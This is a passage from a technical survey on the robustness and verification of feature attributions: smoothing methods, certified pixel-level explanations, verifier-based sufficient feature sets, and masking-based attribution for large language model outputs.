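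Methods that use only the model's outputs are partly protected against small input changes. If a change to the input moves the output by at most $c$, both on the full input and with feature $i$ masked, the leave-one-out score of feature $i$ changes by at most $2c$. The same limit applies to exact Shapley values if the output moves by at most $c$ on every masked input. In the example above, the leave-one-out score of $x_2$ never exceeds 0.01. The ranking can still change, because many pixels have scores close to zero and a tiny shift can reorder them.

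### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 multiplies the gradient for $x_2$ by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. The attack now moves the score of $x_2$ from 0.011 to −0.011, while the score of $x_1$ stays at 1. SmoothGrad usually uses around 50 noisy copies, so it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

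The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output, so SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a smoothed model. This model averages the output over noise added to the input, while Multiplicative Smoothing averages over random masks.

Gan and colleagues use the noisy copies for a significance test, called MeTFA. They object that an average is sensitive to extreme values and that its usual error bars need many samples. Their test therefore concerns the median score of a pixel over noisy copies. If the median is at or below a threshold $h$, each copy has at most a 50% chance of giving a score above $h$. When $k$ of $N$ copies do so and $k$ is more than half of $N$, the p-value is

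$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,0.5^N$$

Gan and colleagues' method sets the threshold by dividing all sampled scores into a high and a low group. With ten copies, their default, a pixel needs at least nine scores above the threshold to count as important at the 5% level, since nine give a p-value of 0.011 and eight give 0.055. The same test in the other direction identifies unimportant pixels, and the rest remain undecided.

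The error rate applies to each pixel separately. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a Bonferroni correction would require at least 20 copies, and all 20 would have to agree.

MeTFA also produces a smoothed attribution, which averages only the scores inside a confidence interval for the median. Gan and colleagues tested it on DenseNet169 with RISE, a method that computes scores by running the model on randomly masked copies of the image. The average standard deviation of the scores under small random changes fell from 0.116 to about 0.05. The improvement was similar when the test used a different kind of noise from the method. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, because each smoothed attribution combines ten ordinary ones.

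### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

Instead of averaging over noisy copies, Myana and colleagues change how Integrated Gradients divides the credit. Their method, ERIG, follows the same straight path from the reference input. At each step, it takes the change in the model's output and distributes it among the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)}\big[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/T}}$$

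Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th point on the path and $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point. The weights add up to 1 and are the most even ones (those with the highest entropy) that still reach a required average squared gradient. A high temperature $T$ makes them more even, so a sudden jump in one gradient has less effect. Myana and colleagues recommend $T = 3$.

In "not bad film", this evenness gives credit to "film", which the model ignores. At a temperature of 3, ERIG gives "not" 0.15, "bad" 0.13 and "film" 0.12. The total of 0.4 is correct, but "film" gets nearly a third of it. At a very high temperature, every word would get 0.13. How strongly this affects a real image depends on how large the squared gradients are compared with $T$.

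Myana and colleagues split the change in an attribution into two parts. The first comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and they regard it as the change a faithful method should show. The second comes from the change in the weights. For a small change $\eta$ to the input, the size of the second part is at most about

$$\frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,\|x-x'\|}{2T}\,\|\eta\|$$

where $L_f$ limits how fast the output can change and $L_g$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Doubling the temperature halves this bound. It isn't a usable certificate, because nobody can compute good values of $L_f$ and $L_g$ for a large network.

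The evidence therefore comes from experiments. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG was on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best method. But two of the three measures in that average depend on the size of the attribution scores, so dividing every score by ten would look like a tenfold improvement. The third measure divides the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input. The table gives this ratio on ImageNet, first for the worst of 50 random changes per image and then for the attack. The attack figures are medians across images.

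| Network | Integrated Gradients, random | Integrated Gradients, attack | ERIG, random | ERIG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

ERIG did better in every row, but on EfficientNet the attack raised its ratio from 1.3 to 14.2, so random changes can greatly underestimate the worst case. Under random changes, ERIG's ratio was 1.4 to 12.7 times lower than that of the best other method. On a vision transformer trained to recognise pet breeds, ERIG was the worst of the six methods tested.

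A map that never changed would have a perfect ratio of zero, so these results need support from other tests. ERIG performed about as well as the strongest competing method when the researchers deleted or inserted the top-ranked pixels. On the ImageNet networks, its maps matched the object's outline about 28% better on average than those of the next-best method.

### Certificates for the whole attribution

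A certificate, unlike an attack, must give an upper bound on the difference between the attributions of $x$ and $x+\delta$ that holds for every change $\delta$ up to a given length. The length of $\delta$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In 2023, Wang and Kong approximated this worst case by assuming the network is linear near the input. Their calculation also required the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for large images. Their 2024 method avoids the linearity assumption by certifying a smoothed attribution $h(x)$, the average of an ordinary attribution $g$ over all points within a distance $r$ of the input.

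The proof rests on how much two balls overlap. When the input moves by $\delta$, the ball of points around it moves too, but many points lie in both balls and contribute equally to both averages. Only the points in exactly one ball can make a difference, so

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \le A, \qquad A = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where $M$ is the greatest possible length of $g$, $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to exactly one ball, and $V_S$ is the volume of a single ball. The network doesn't have to be smooth, but the user does need a valid value for $M$.

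To turn this into a bound on the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attributions point in the same direction, Wang and Kong state that

$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x+\delta)\big) \ge \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + A^2}}$$

This formula's lower bound on the cosine is too high. Suppose there is a single feature and a tenth of the first ball lies outside the second. Let $g$ be 1 on that tenth, 0 on the overlap and −1 on the part of the second ball outside the first. The smoothed scores are then 0.1 and −0.1, so the cosine is −1, but with $M = 1$ and $V_U/V_S = 0.2$ the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. The formula is valid only for shifts at right angles to $h(x)$, and the shift here is in the opposite direction to $h(x)$. The bound on $A$ itself guarantees a cosine of at least $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$ if $A$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, and guarantees nothing otherwise.

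For a 224 × 224 colour image, a ball with a radius of 58 gives each input value a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the input moves by 0.10, the balls around the original and shifted inputs share 74% of their volume, and $A$ is $0.52M$. The corrected bound is therefore useful only if the smoothed attribution is more than half as long as the longest possible attribution. This is hard to meet because averaging gradients that point in different directions shortens the result.

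Wang and Kong also attacked the attributions directly. On an ordinary network, smoothing raised the overlap between the top-ranked features before and after the attack from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. Training the network to resist attacks mattered more. On three networks trained this way, the overlap without smoothing was between 0.68 and 0.84, and smoothing lowered it on two of them. However, such training can't help explain an existing model.

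A single similarity value can also hide a serious local change. Suppose an attribution gives equal scores to 100 pixels and zero to the rest. If ten of those scores move to pixels that had zero, the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions is still 0.9, even if the ten pixels that lost their scores covered the tumour in a medical scan.

### Certificates for single pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. Their method works with any attribution method:

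1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 to every input value.
2. Compute an attribution for each copy, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and label the others "unimportant".
3. For each pixel, test whether one label would occur in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies.
4. Certify that label if the test succeeds, and abstain otherwise.

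The 75% threshold determines the size of the changes the certificate covers. Call the threshold $q$, and suppose the input moves by $\delta$. The noisy copies then move by $\delta$ too, and some may get a different label. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates the images where the pixel is important from those where it isn't. If a share $q$ of the copies lies on the original side, the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from the image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. After the move, the share on that side is

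$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

It stays above one half as long as the change is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

More noise or a higher threshold gives a larger radius. With a threshold of 50%, the radius would be zero, so a MeTFA-style test, which checks only whether more than half of the copies agree, does not measure the effect of the worst possible change.

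An input change within the radius can shrink the majority but not reverse it. After a change of length 0.05, the majority's worst-case share is 63%, so a new run on the changed image might abstain on that pixel.

The certificate relies on a sample, so it holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. To pass at that level, a single pixel needs the same label in at least 89 of the 100 copies, and more if the confidence must cover all pixels at once. Anani and colleagues found that no method could certify anything at a threshold of 95%. The sample was too small for that, since a label with a true share of exactly 95% would appear in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, more than the 0.1% error the test allows.

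### RISE, LRP and the other methods

Anani and colleagues applied this procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, four convolutional and one vision transformer. They used 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. Two methods gave the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness.

RISE starts from a coarse grid of 6 × 6 cells, switches on each cell with a probability of 10% and enlarges the grid into a mask with soft edges. It makes 6,000 such masks and runs the model on each masked image. A pixel scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. RISE needs no access to the inside of the network, but certifying its explanation of one image takes 600,000 model calls. It is probably robust partly because the coarse grid gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so mainly the edges of the highlighted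 area can change.

The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes credit backwards through the network. In its basic form, each unit divides its credit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a credit of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The version in the study used only positive contributions in most convolutional layers, which avoids dividing by a total near zero when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, but needs different rules for different types of layer. Anani and colleagues did not test it on the transformer.

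To measure localisation, they arranged four photographs from different classes in a square and explained the class of one of them. The score was the share of pixels certified as important that fell in the correct photograph, so chance level is 25%. They calculated attributions at the input and at the last layer with a spatial layout, and enlarged the latter to image size.

At the input layer, the plain gradient had the best localisation score on ResNet-18, but almost no pixels were certified, so the score is based on very few pixels. At the final layer, its certification rate was among the highest but its localisation was no better than chance, because it produced a grid pattern that hardly depended on the image. A high certification rate is therefore not evidence that an attribution is informative.

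The choice of $K$ can also inflate the rate. With $K = 5$, a random ranking labels each pixel "unimportant" in 95% of the copies on average, well above the 75% threshold, so nearly every pixel would be certified given enough copies. Anani and colleagues plot important and unimportant pixels separately, and the share certified as important is the more useful figure.

Occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, was a strong simple baseline. It localised about as well as RISE at both the input and final layers. Few of its pixels were certifiable at the input, but at the final layer it was among the methods with the best balance. On the transformer, RISE kept its balance better than the other methods.

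In a deletion test on ResNet-18, removing the pixels certified as important lowered the network's confidence fastest for LRP and RISE at the input layer. At the final layer, even the uninformative gradient patterns made confidence drop steeply, probably because deleting pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the image itself.

### How small the certified changes are

The radius of 0.10 applies to the whole image. Spread evenly over all 150,528 input values, it allows each to change by

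$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00026$$

Anani and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. If black is 0 and full brightness is 1, an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so this change is a fifteenth of one step. The certificate would cover images in which about 650 of the 150,528 values differ by one step, or in which a single value differs by 25 steps. Saving the photograph again with stronger compression could easily change it by more than the limit.

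The added noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 38 brightness steps on the same scale. Its typical length across the whole image is 58, nearly 600 times the certified radius. The method averages over images with clearly visible noise to guarantee that the explanation survives an invisible change. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which require even more noise, and most methods certified fewer pixels at those radii.

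### When an explanation should change

Robustness isn't always desirable, because the model's reasoning may change within the radius. For example, a model might return the larger of two features. At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the output follows the first feature, so the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. At $(1.00, 1.01)$ the two values swap. The output has changed by only 0.01, but the sudden change in the attribution is correct because a small increase in the first feature no longer has any effect.

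SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 gives the features scores of 0.52 and 0.48 at the first input, and 0.48 and 0.52 at the second. These scores are more robust, and they are reasonably accurate for larger changes, since raising either feature by 0.1 would increase the output at both inputs. But they obscure which feature determines the output at the exact input. The amount of noise should therefore match the size of the changes the user cares about.

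The split that Myana and colleagues propose doesn't separate real changes from noise here. On the path from $(0, 0)$, the output rises almost identically for both inputs, so nearly the whole switch appears as a change in the weights, the part that ERIG suppresses. At a temperature of 3, ERIG gives the two features 0.58 and 0.42 before the switch and 0.42 and 0.59 after it.

A pixel can be certified as "important" throughout the radius even if the original model's predicted class changes within it. Running the model on the same 100 noisy copies also gives 100 predictions, which can help detect such changes. If at least 89 agree, the smoothed model's prediction is certified for the same radius of 0.10 at the same confidence level, though the original model's prediction could still change within that radius.

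## Proving that a set of features is enough

A set of features is sufficient if, as long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the other features can alter the predicted class. Such a set is also called an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. A stability test cannot show what would happen if a hidden pixel were darker or a hidden word were different, because it reveals hidden features at their original values. Showing that a set is sufficient usually takes a mathematical proof, because there are too many allowed values to test.

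### What counts as enough

Let $x_S$ be the features in the set $S$, fixed at their values in the input $x$, and let $z_{\bar S}$ be new values for all the others. The set is sufficient if

$$\text{class}(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the region of allowed inputs. In the strictest version, $\Omega$ is the whole input space, so each free feature can take any value in its range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses this definition for neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use a small ball around the input, in which each free feature may move by at most a radius $\varepsilon$. All the free features may move at once.

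*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) also describes a much weaker version, in which the free features take only their values in the reference input. Checking it takes one model call and amounts to the consistency test for selected features.

In "not bad film", {not, bad} is sufficient in this weak sense, because masking "film" leaves the output at 0.4. It is also minimal, meaning that dropping either word makes the review negative.

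To see the effect of a ball, we can again use the formula $-0.2a - 0.6b + 1.2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ control how strongly "not" and "bad" are present. Both start at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1.

| Largest allowed change | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | the empty set |
| 0.35 | {not} and {bad} |
| 0.5 | {not} |
| 0.7 or more | {not, bad} |

With a radius of 0.2, the output never falls below 0.128, so the review stays positive even if no word is fixed. The explanation is then empty, although deleting either "not" or "bad" would make the review negative. A sufficient set within a small ball shows which features protect the prediction from small changes, and these may differ from the features the prediction depends on.

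A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_1\}$ are both minimal. A simple rule with this pattern returns "yes" if $x_1$ is on, or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both on. When all three are on, fixing $x_1$ is enough, and so is fixing the other two. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a minimal set subset-minimal and the smallest one cardinally minimal.

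### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method for finding a minimal set is a greedy algorithm, which makes one decision at a time and never goes back:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature, and use a program called a verifier to determine whether any allowed values of the free features change the class.
3. If the class cannot change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
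4. Repeat the second and third steps for each remaining feature.

In the toy example with a radius of 0.35, we can apply this by freeing "not" first. The output stays at or above 0.05, so "not" remains free. If we also free "bad", the output can fall to −0.013, so we must fix "bad" again. "Film" has no effect, so it stays free and the result is {bad}. If we start with "bad" instead, the result is {not}.

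One pass is enough to make the set minimal, because if freeing a feature early in the pass allows the class to change, freeing it later, when more features are free, also does. The masked version lacks this property, which is why one more patch could change the goldfish prediction.

The queries must be made in sequence, not in parallel, because each has to take account of the features already free. In the rule above, freeing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone is safe, but freeing both allows the answer to become "no". The basic algorithm needs one query per feature, or 784 for a small image of a handwritten digit and 50,176 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

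The order can change the size of the set considerably. For images of digits, Bassan and colleagues found an average of 153 fixed pixels when they started by trying to free the pixels to which the output was least sensitive. The average was 176 with an order based on Shapley values and 231 when they went through the image in order. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter. However, the proof of sufficiency is valid for any order, so a poor attribution can only make the set larger than necessary.

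### What the verifier does

Given a network and a region of inputs, a verifier either proves that the network predicts the same class throughout the region or returns a counterexample. The least computationally demanding kind of proof bounds each neuron's value with an interval, layer by layer. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that predicts class 2 for the input $(0, 1, 1)$. They fix the second and third features and let the first range from 0 to 1. One neuron in the next layer computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. At the output, class 1 scores between 15 and 22, and class 2 scores between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features are sufficient for the prediction.

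If the ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive, because interval arithmetic treats neurons that share inputs as independent. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each range from 0 to 1. Adding the intervals gives an upper limit of 2, but the true sum never exceeds 1. Splitting the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$ gives the correct limit of 1, because one term is zero in each half.

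A branch-and-bound verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem at a ReLU whose input could have either sign, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 uncertain ReLUs can produce about a million.

Better programming is unlikely to remove this worst case, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one model call, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes "a AND b", and $1 - a$ computes "NOT a". A network can therefore encode a complicated logical formula, and finding an input that changes the class can mean finding truth values that satisfy the formula, which no known algorithm does efficiently in every case.

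Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, for a ball, this problem is among the hardest in the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Roughly, it requires searching over sets when checking each one is already hard. With $d$ features, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of slightly less than $\sqrt{d}$ of the smallest is just as hard in the worst case. With masking, each check is fast, but finding the smallest set is still NP-complete because there are so many sets to consider.

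### Proving it on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by merging neurons that behave alike within the ball. Many sigmoid neurons, for example, stay close to their maximum of 1. If a neuron's output always lies between 0.98 and 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, its contribution lies between 2.94 and 3. The method removes the neuron and adds that interval to the next layer. The smaller network returns a range for each class that always contains the original network's output.

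A proof on the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. A failed proof may just mean that the ranges are too wide, so the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm restores some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step, up to the full network if necessary.

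The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each digit image has 784 pixels, and each of the others has 1,024. The weight counts in the table follow from the listed layer sizes. The set sizes are averages after time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds, respectively.

| Dataset | Weights | Radius | Time, original network | Time, with merging | Set size, original network | Set size, with merging |
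|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The sets are smaller because of the time limits, since both algorithms would reach the same set given enough time. Even with merging, a traffic sign took almost three hours.

The radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the ball contains no other image such a file could store. A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee but a longer explanation. In a separate test on MNIST, the average set grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012.

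### When the verifier runs out of time

In practice, verifiers often reach their time limit without an answer, in which case the greedy algorithm can keep the feature fixed. The resulting set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a verifier with more time could have freed.

On the largest network in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), the greedy approach took over seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It left an average of 731 pixels fixed and found no counterexamples, so it had not shown that any of those pixels was necessary.

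The algorithm divides the features into three groups. "Invariants" are features that the verifier has proved can vary together without a counterexample. "Counterfactuals" are features that led to a counterexample when allowed to vary, and "unknowns" are those for which the verifier ran out of time. The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. While testing further features, the algorithm also lets the unknowns vary, which makes counterexamples much easier to find.

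A counterexample may depend on changes to the unknown features, which the explanation holds fixed. A "counterfactual" pixel therefore may not be needed in the final set, and a stronger verifier might still be able to free it.

Their algorithm, FaVeX, also saves time in three ways. It first tries to free large groups of features, halves a group when the proof fails, and switches to one feature at a time once a proof fails for a single feature. It reuses the case splits from earlier queries. It starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input found so far and varies only the newly freed features. On a network with 100 ReLUs and CIFAR-10 images, FaVeX took 14 seconds on average, compared with 468 seconds for purely sequential queries.

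| Network | ReLUs | Dataset and radius | Set size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

The first two rows give standard sets, averaged over 100 images. The other rows include unknowns, and the CNN-7 results come from only three images per dataset. The radii are much larger than those in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, but the two convolutional networks were trained to resist input changes. Even so, the explanation for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 covers almost three quarters of the image, so it does little to narrow down the reason for the prediction.

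The order of the features affected the size of the set here too. For traffic signs on FC-50x2, the average set had 287 pixels with the best order and 852 with the worst.

Boumazouza and colleagues avoid choosing an order for most features. Their method, FAME, uses a linear upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. If $b_i$ is the bound for rival $i$ at the original input and $c_{ij}$ is the most that feature $j$ can add, the method can free a whole group $A$ at once when

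$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i$$

Suppose there is one rival class with a bound of −2, and freeing three features could add 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 to it. We can free the first two together because the total, −0.8, is still below zero. Freeing the third as well would raise it to 0.7, so it stays in the set. The bounds are conservative, so the set may be larger than necessary. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

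All these networks are far smaller than current large models. CNN-7 has 17.2 million parameters, and a language model with 100 billion has nearly 6,000 times as many. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small compared with those in many real applications, and that other architectures would first need better verifiers. Text is also difficult because words don't change by small amounts. The language test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* varied a numerical representation of the sentence instead of its words. The test took under a second, but the network was small and had few non-linear units.

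### Guaranteeing confidence as well as the class

The model's confidence can fall sharply even when the class is certain to stay the same. In the toy example with a radius of 0.5, fixing "not" keeps the review positive, but the output can fall from 0.4 to 0.1. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) addresses this problem for XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. A positive total $s$ means class +1, and the model's probability for that class is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

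For each set of fixed features, a solver finds the lowest total that any values of the free features can produce. The greedy algorithm frees a feature only if this lowest total stays above a threshold, such as 75% of the total for the original input. For class −1, the signs are reversed. The proof covers all possible values of the free features, not just those in a small ball around the original input.

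The drawback is clearest on Spambase, a collection of emails each described by 57 features. The table gives averages for 100 emails that the model assigned to class +1, with an average probability of 0.92.

| Required share of the original total | Features in the set | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| none, only the class | 13.25 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 15.15 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 17.45 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 19.12 | 0.89 |

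An ordinary sufficient set thus guaranteed a probability only slightly above 0.5, even though the predictions were usually confident. Raising the guarantee to 0.89 took about six more features. The 75% threshold applies to the total before it is converted to a probability, so it does not mean 75% confidence.

A stronger guarantee doesn't always need a longer explanation. For 34% of these emails, Chagas and colleagues found a set of the same size with a higher guaranteed probability. These results don't show that the method would work for large neural networks. The solver must find the worst case for each candidate set, and for a network this would be at least as hard as checking whether the class can change.

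### Anchors: sampling instead of proof

Anchors, introduced in 2018 by the researchers who developed LIME, replaces the proof with random samples. It looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same in most cases. In the notation of Bassan, Eliav and Gur, the requirement is

$$P_{z \sim D}\big(\text{class}(z) = \text{class}(x) \,\big|\, z_S = x_S\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The left side is the set's precision, and $D$ is the distribution from which the method draws new values for the free features. The stability rate is also a probability, but it comes from revealing original features instead of drawing new values.

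Anchors estimates precision from a sample, so its guarantee has some chance of being wrong. For a single feature set chosen in advance, 59 samples without a change of class are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the precision is at least 95%. Searching through many candidate sets requires more samples, because one of them may pass by luck.

The result also depends on $D$. Suppose we fix "not" and mask each of the other words with a probability of 5%. The review stays positive whenever "bad" remains visible, so {not} has a precision of 95%. If we raise the masking probability to 50%, the precision falls to 50%.

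Bassan and colleagues found that 25% of the sets from Anchors on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on GTSRB were sufficient in the strict sense within their small balls. For SIS, another method without proofs, the shares were 22%, 0% and 6%. These results are consistent with the precision guarantee, because one rare counterexample makes a set insufficient, but they show that high precision is poor evidence of protection against an adversary. However, Anchors needs only model calls and took about half a second for an MNIST image, compared with two minutes for the proof.

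### More than one valid set

Proving that one set of features is sufficient does not rule out other sufficient sets. Chagas and colleagues give an example from the Adult census dataset. The ordinary set for one person fixes occupation, age, capital gain, years of education and family relationship. A second set, with a stronger confidence guarantee, leaves out occupation and age and adds capital loss, working hours and marital status. Someone who saw only the second set might conclude that age played no part in the prediction, even though age belongs to the first.

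Users can check with a single query whether a feature belongs to every sufficient set. They fix all the other features, let this one vary and test whether the class can change. If the class can change, every sufficient set must include this feature. Otherwise, the other features together form a sufficient set. This test is leave-one-out with the worst allowed value in place of a neutral one. The queries for different features can run in parallel. In the toy example, "not" and "bad" both belong to every sufficient set when they can vary over their full range, but neither does when the radius is 0.35.

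## Attribution for large language models

Proofs of sufficiency work only for networks thousands of times smaller than a large language model, so attributions for these models mostly come from masking parts of the prompt and running the model again. The calculation is much the same as for a classifier, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The user must therefore choose which number to explain before any method can assign scores.

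### Which output to explain

A single token is the simplest target, because choosing it is an ordinary classification with the whole vocabulary as the classes. But one token may be only part of a word or a date, and an answer contains many of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain the probability of the whole answer instead. For an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$, a context $C$ (such as a set of retrieved articles) and a question $Q$, this is

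$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

To explain one sentence of the answer, they multiply the probabilities of only that sentence's tokens and keep the earlier part of the answer unchanged. Each masked prompt then takes one model call, because the model can process it together with the original answer and return all the token probabilities at once, without generating a new answer.

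Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert the probability $p$ into log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a method that adds up scores. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 and a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 both lower the log-odds by 2.2.

The resulting scores show which parts of the context led the model to its answer, not which parts support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a good attribution still points to the misread sentence, while a system that looks for supporting citations may find nothing.

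### Interfaces that return only text

Many commercial services return an answer without its probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that can work without them. The model writes a new answer to each masked prompt, and MExGen measures how similar that answer is to the original. It offers several similarity measures. One compares vectors that represent the meaning of each answer. BERTScore compares the answers token by token, using vectors from a language model. BARTScore uses the probability that a second language model assigns to the original answer when given the new one.

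The choice of measure changes the ranking of the features. The rank correlation between attributions from BERTScore and from a measure close to BARTScore was 0.75 on a summarisation task and 0.83 on a question-answering task. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities where they are available, because the resulting attributions did well on every evaluation measure they used. When only text was available, attributions from BERTScore came closest to those from log probabilities.

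A similarity measure can miss a crucial difference between answers, since "you should take this drug" and "you should not take this drug" share almost every word. For a question with only a few possible answers, checking directly whether the answer changed is safer. If the service chooses tokens at random, its answers vary between runs on the same prompt, so each masked prompt needs several runs.

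### The cost of long prompts

Suppose the context contains 1,000 sentences of 20 words each. Leave-one-out takes 1,001 model calls if each sentence is a feature and 20,001 if each word is. Exact Shapley values for the sentences would take $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) calls.

Smaller models can reduce the compute needed for each call. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by replacing the large model with a smaller one, scoring groups of text before their parts, and pruning the context with the smaller model's scores. Smaller substitutes gave attributions that were less faithful to the large model's.

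MExGen reduces the number of features instead. It works from large units to small ones:

1. Divide the prompt into sentences, and leave out fixed parts such as the label "Context:" or the question itself.
2. Score each sentence.
3. Split the few highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and keep the rest whole.
4. Score the new mixture of sentences and smaller units.

With leave-one-out, splitting three 20-word sentences into words would add only 60 calls to the original 1,001. However, a decisive word in a low-scoring sentence never receives its own score.

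For MExGen's other two scoring methods, the number of calls also grows linearly with the number of features. C-LIME is a version of LIME that masks only a few features at a time and limits the number of masks to a multiple of the number of features. With a multiple of 10, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues give as an example, 1,000 sentences take 10,000 calls. L-SHAP computes a restricted Shapley value by masking only a sentence and its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, covering every combination takes about 4,000 calls. Because L-SHAP never masks distant sentences together, it cannot detect that an answer combines a fact from sentence 3 with one from sentence 800.

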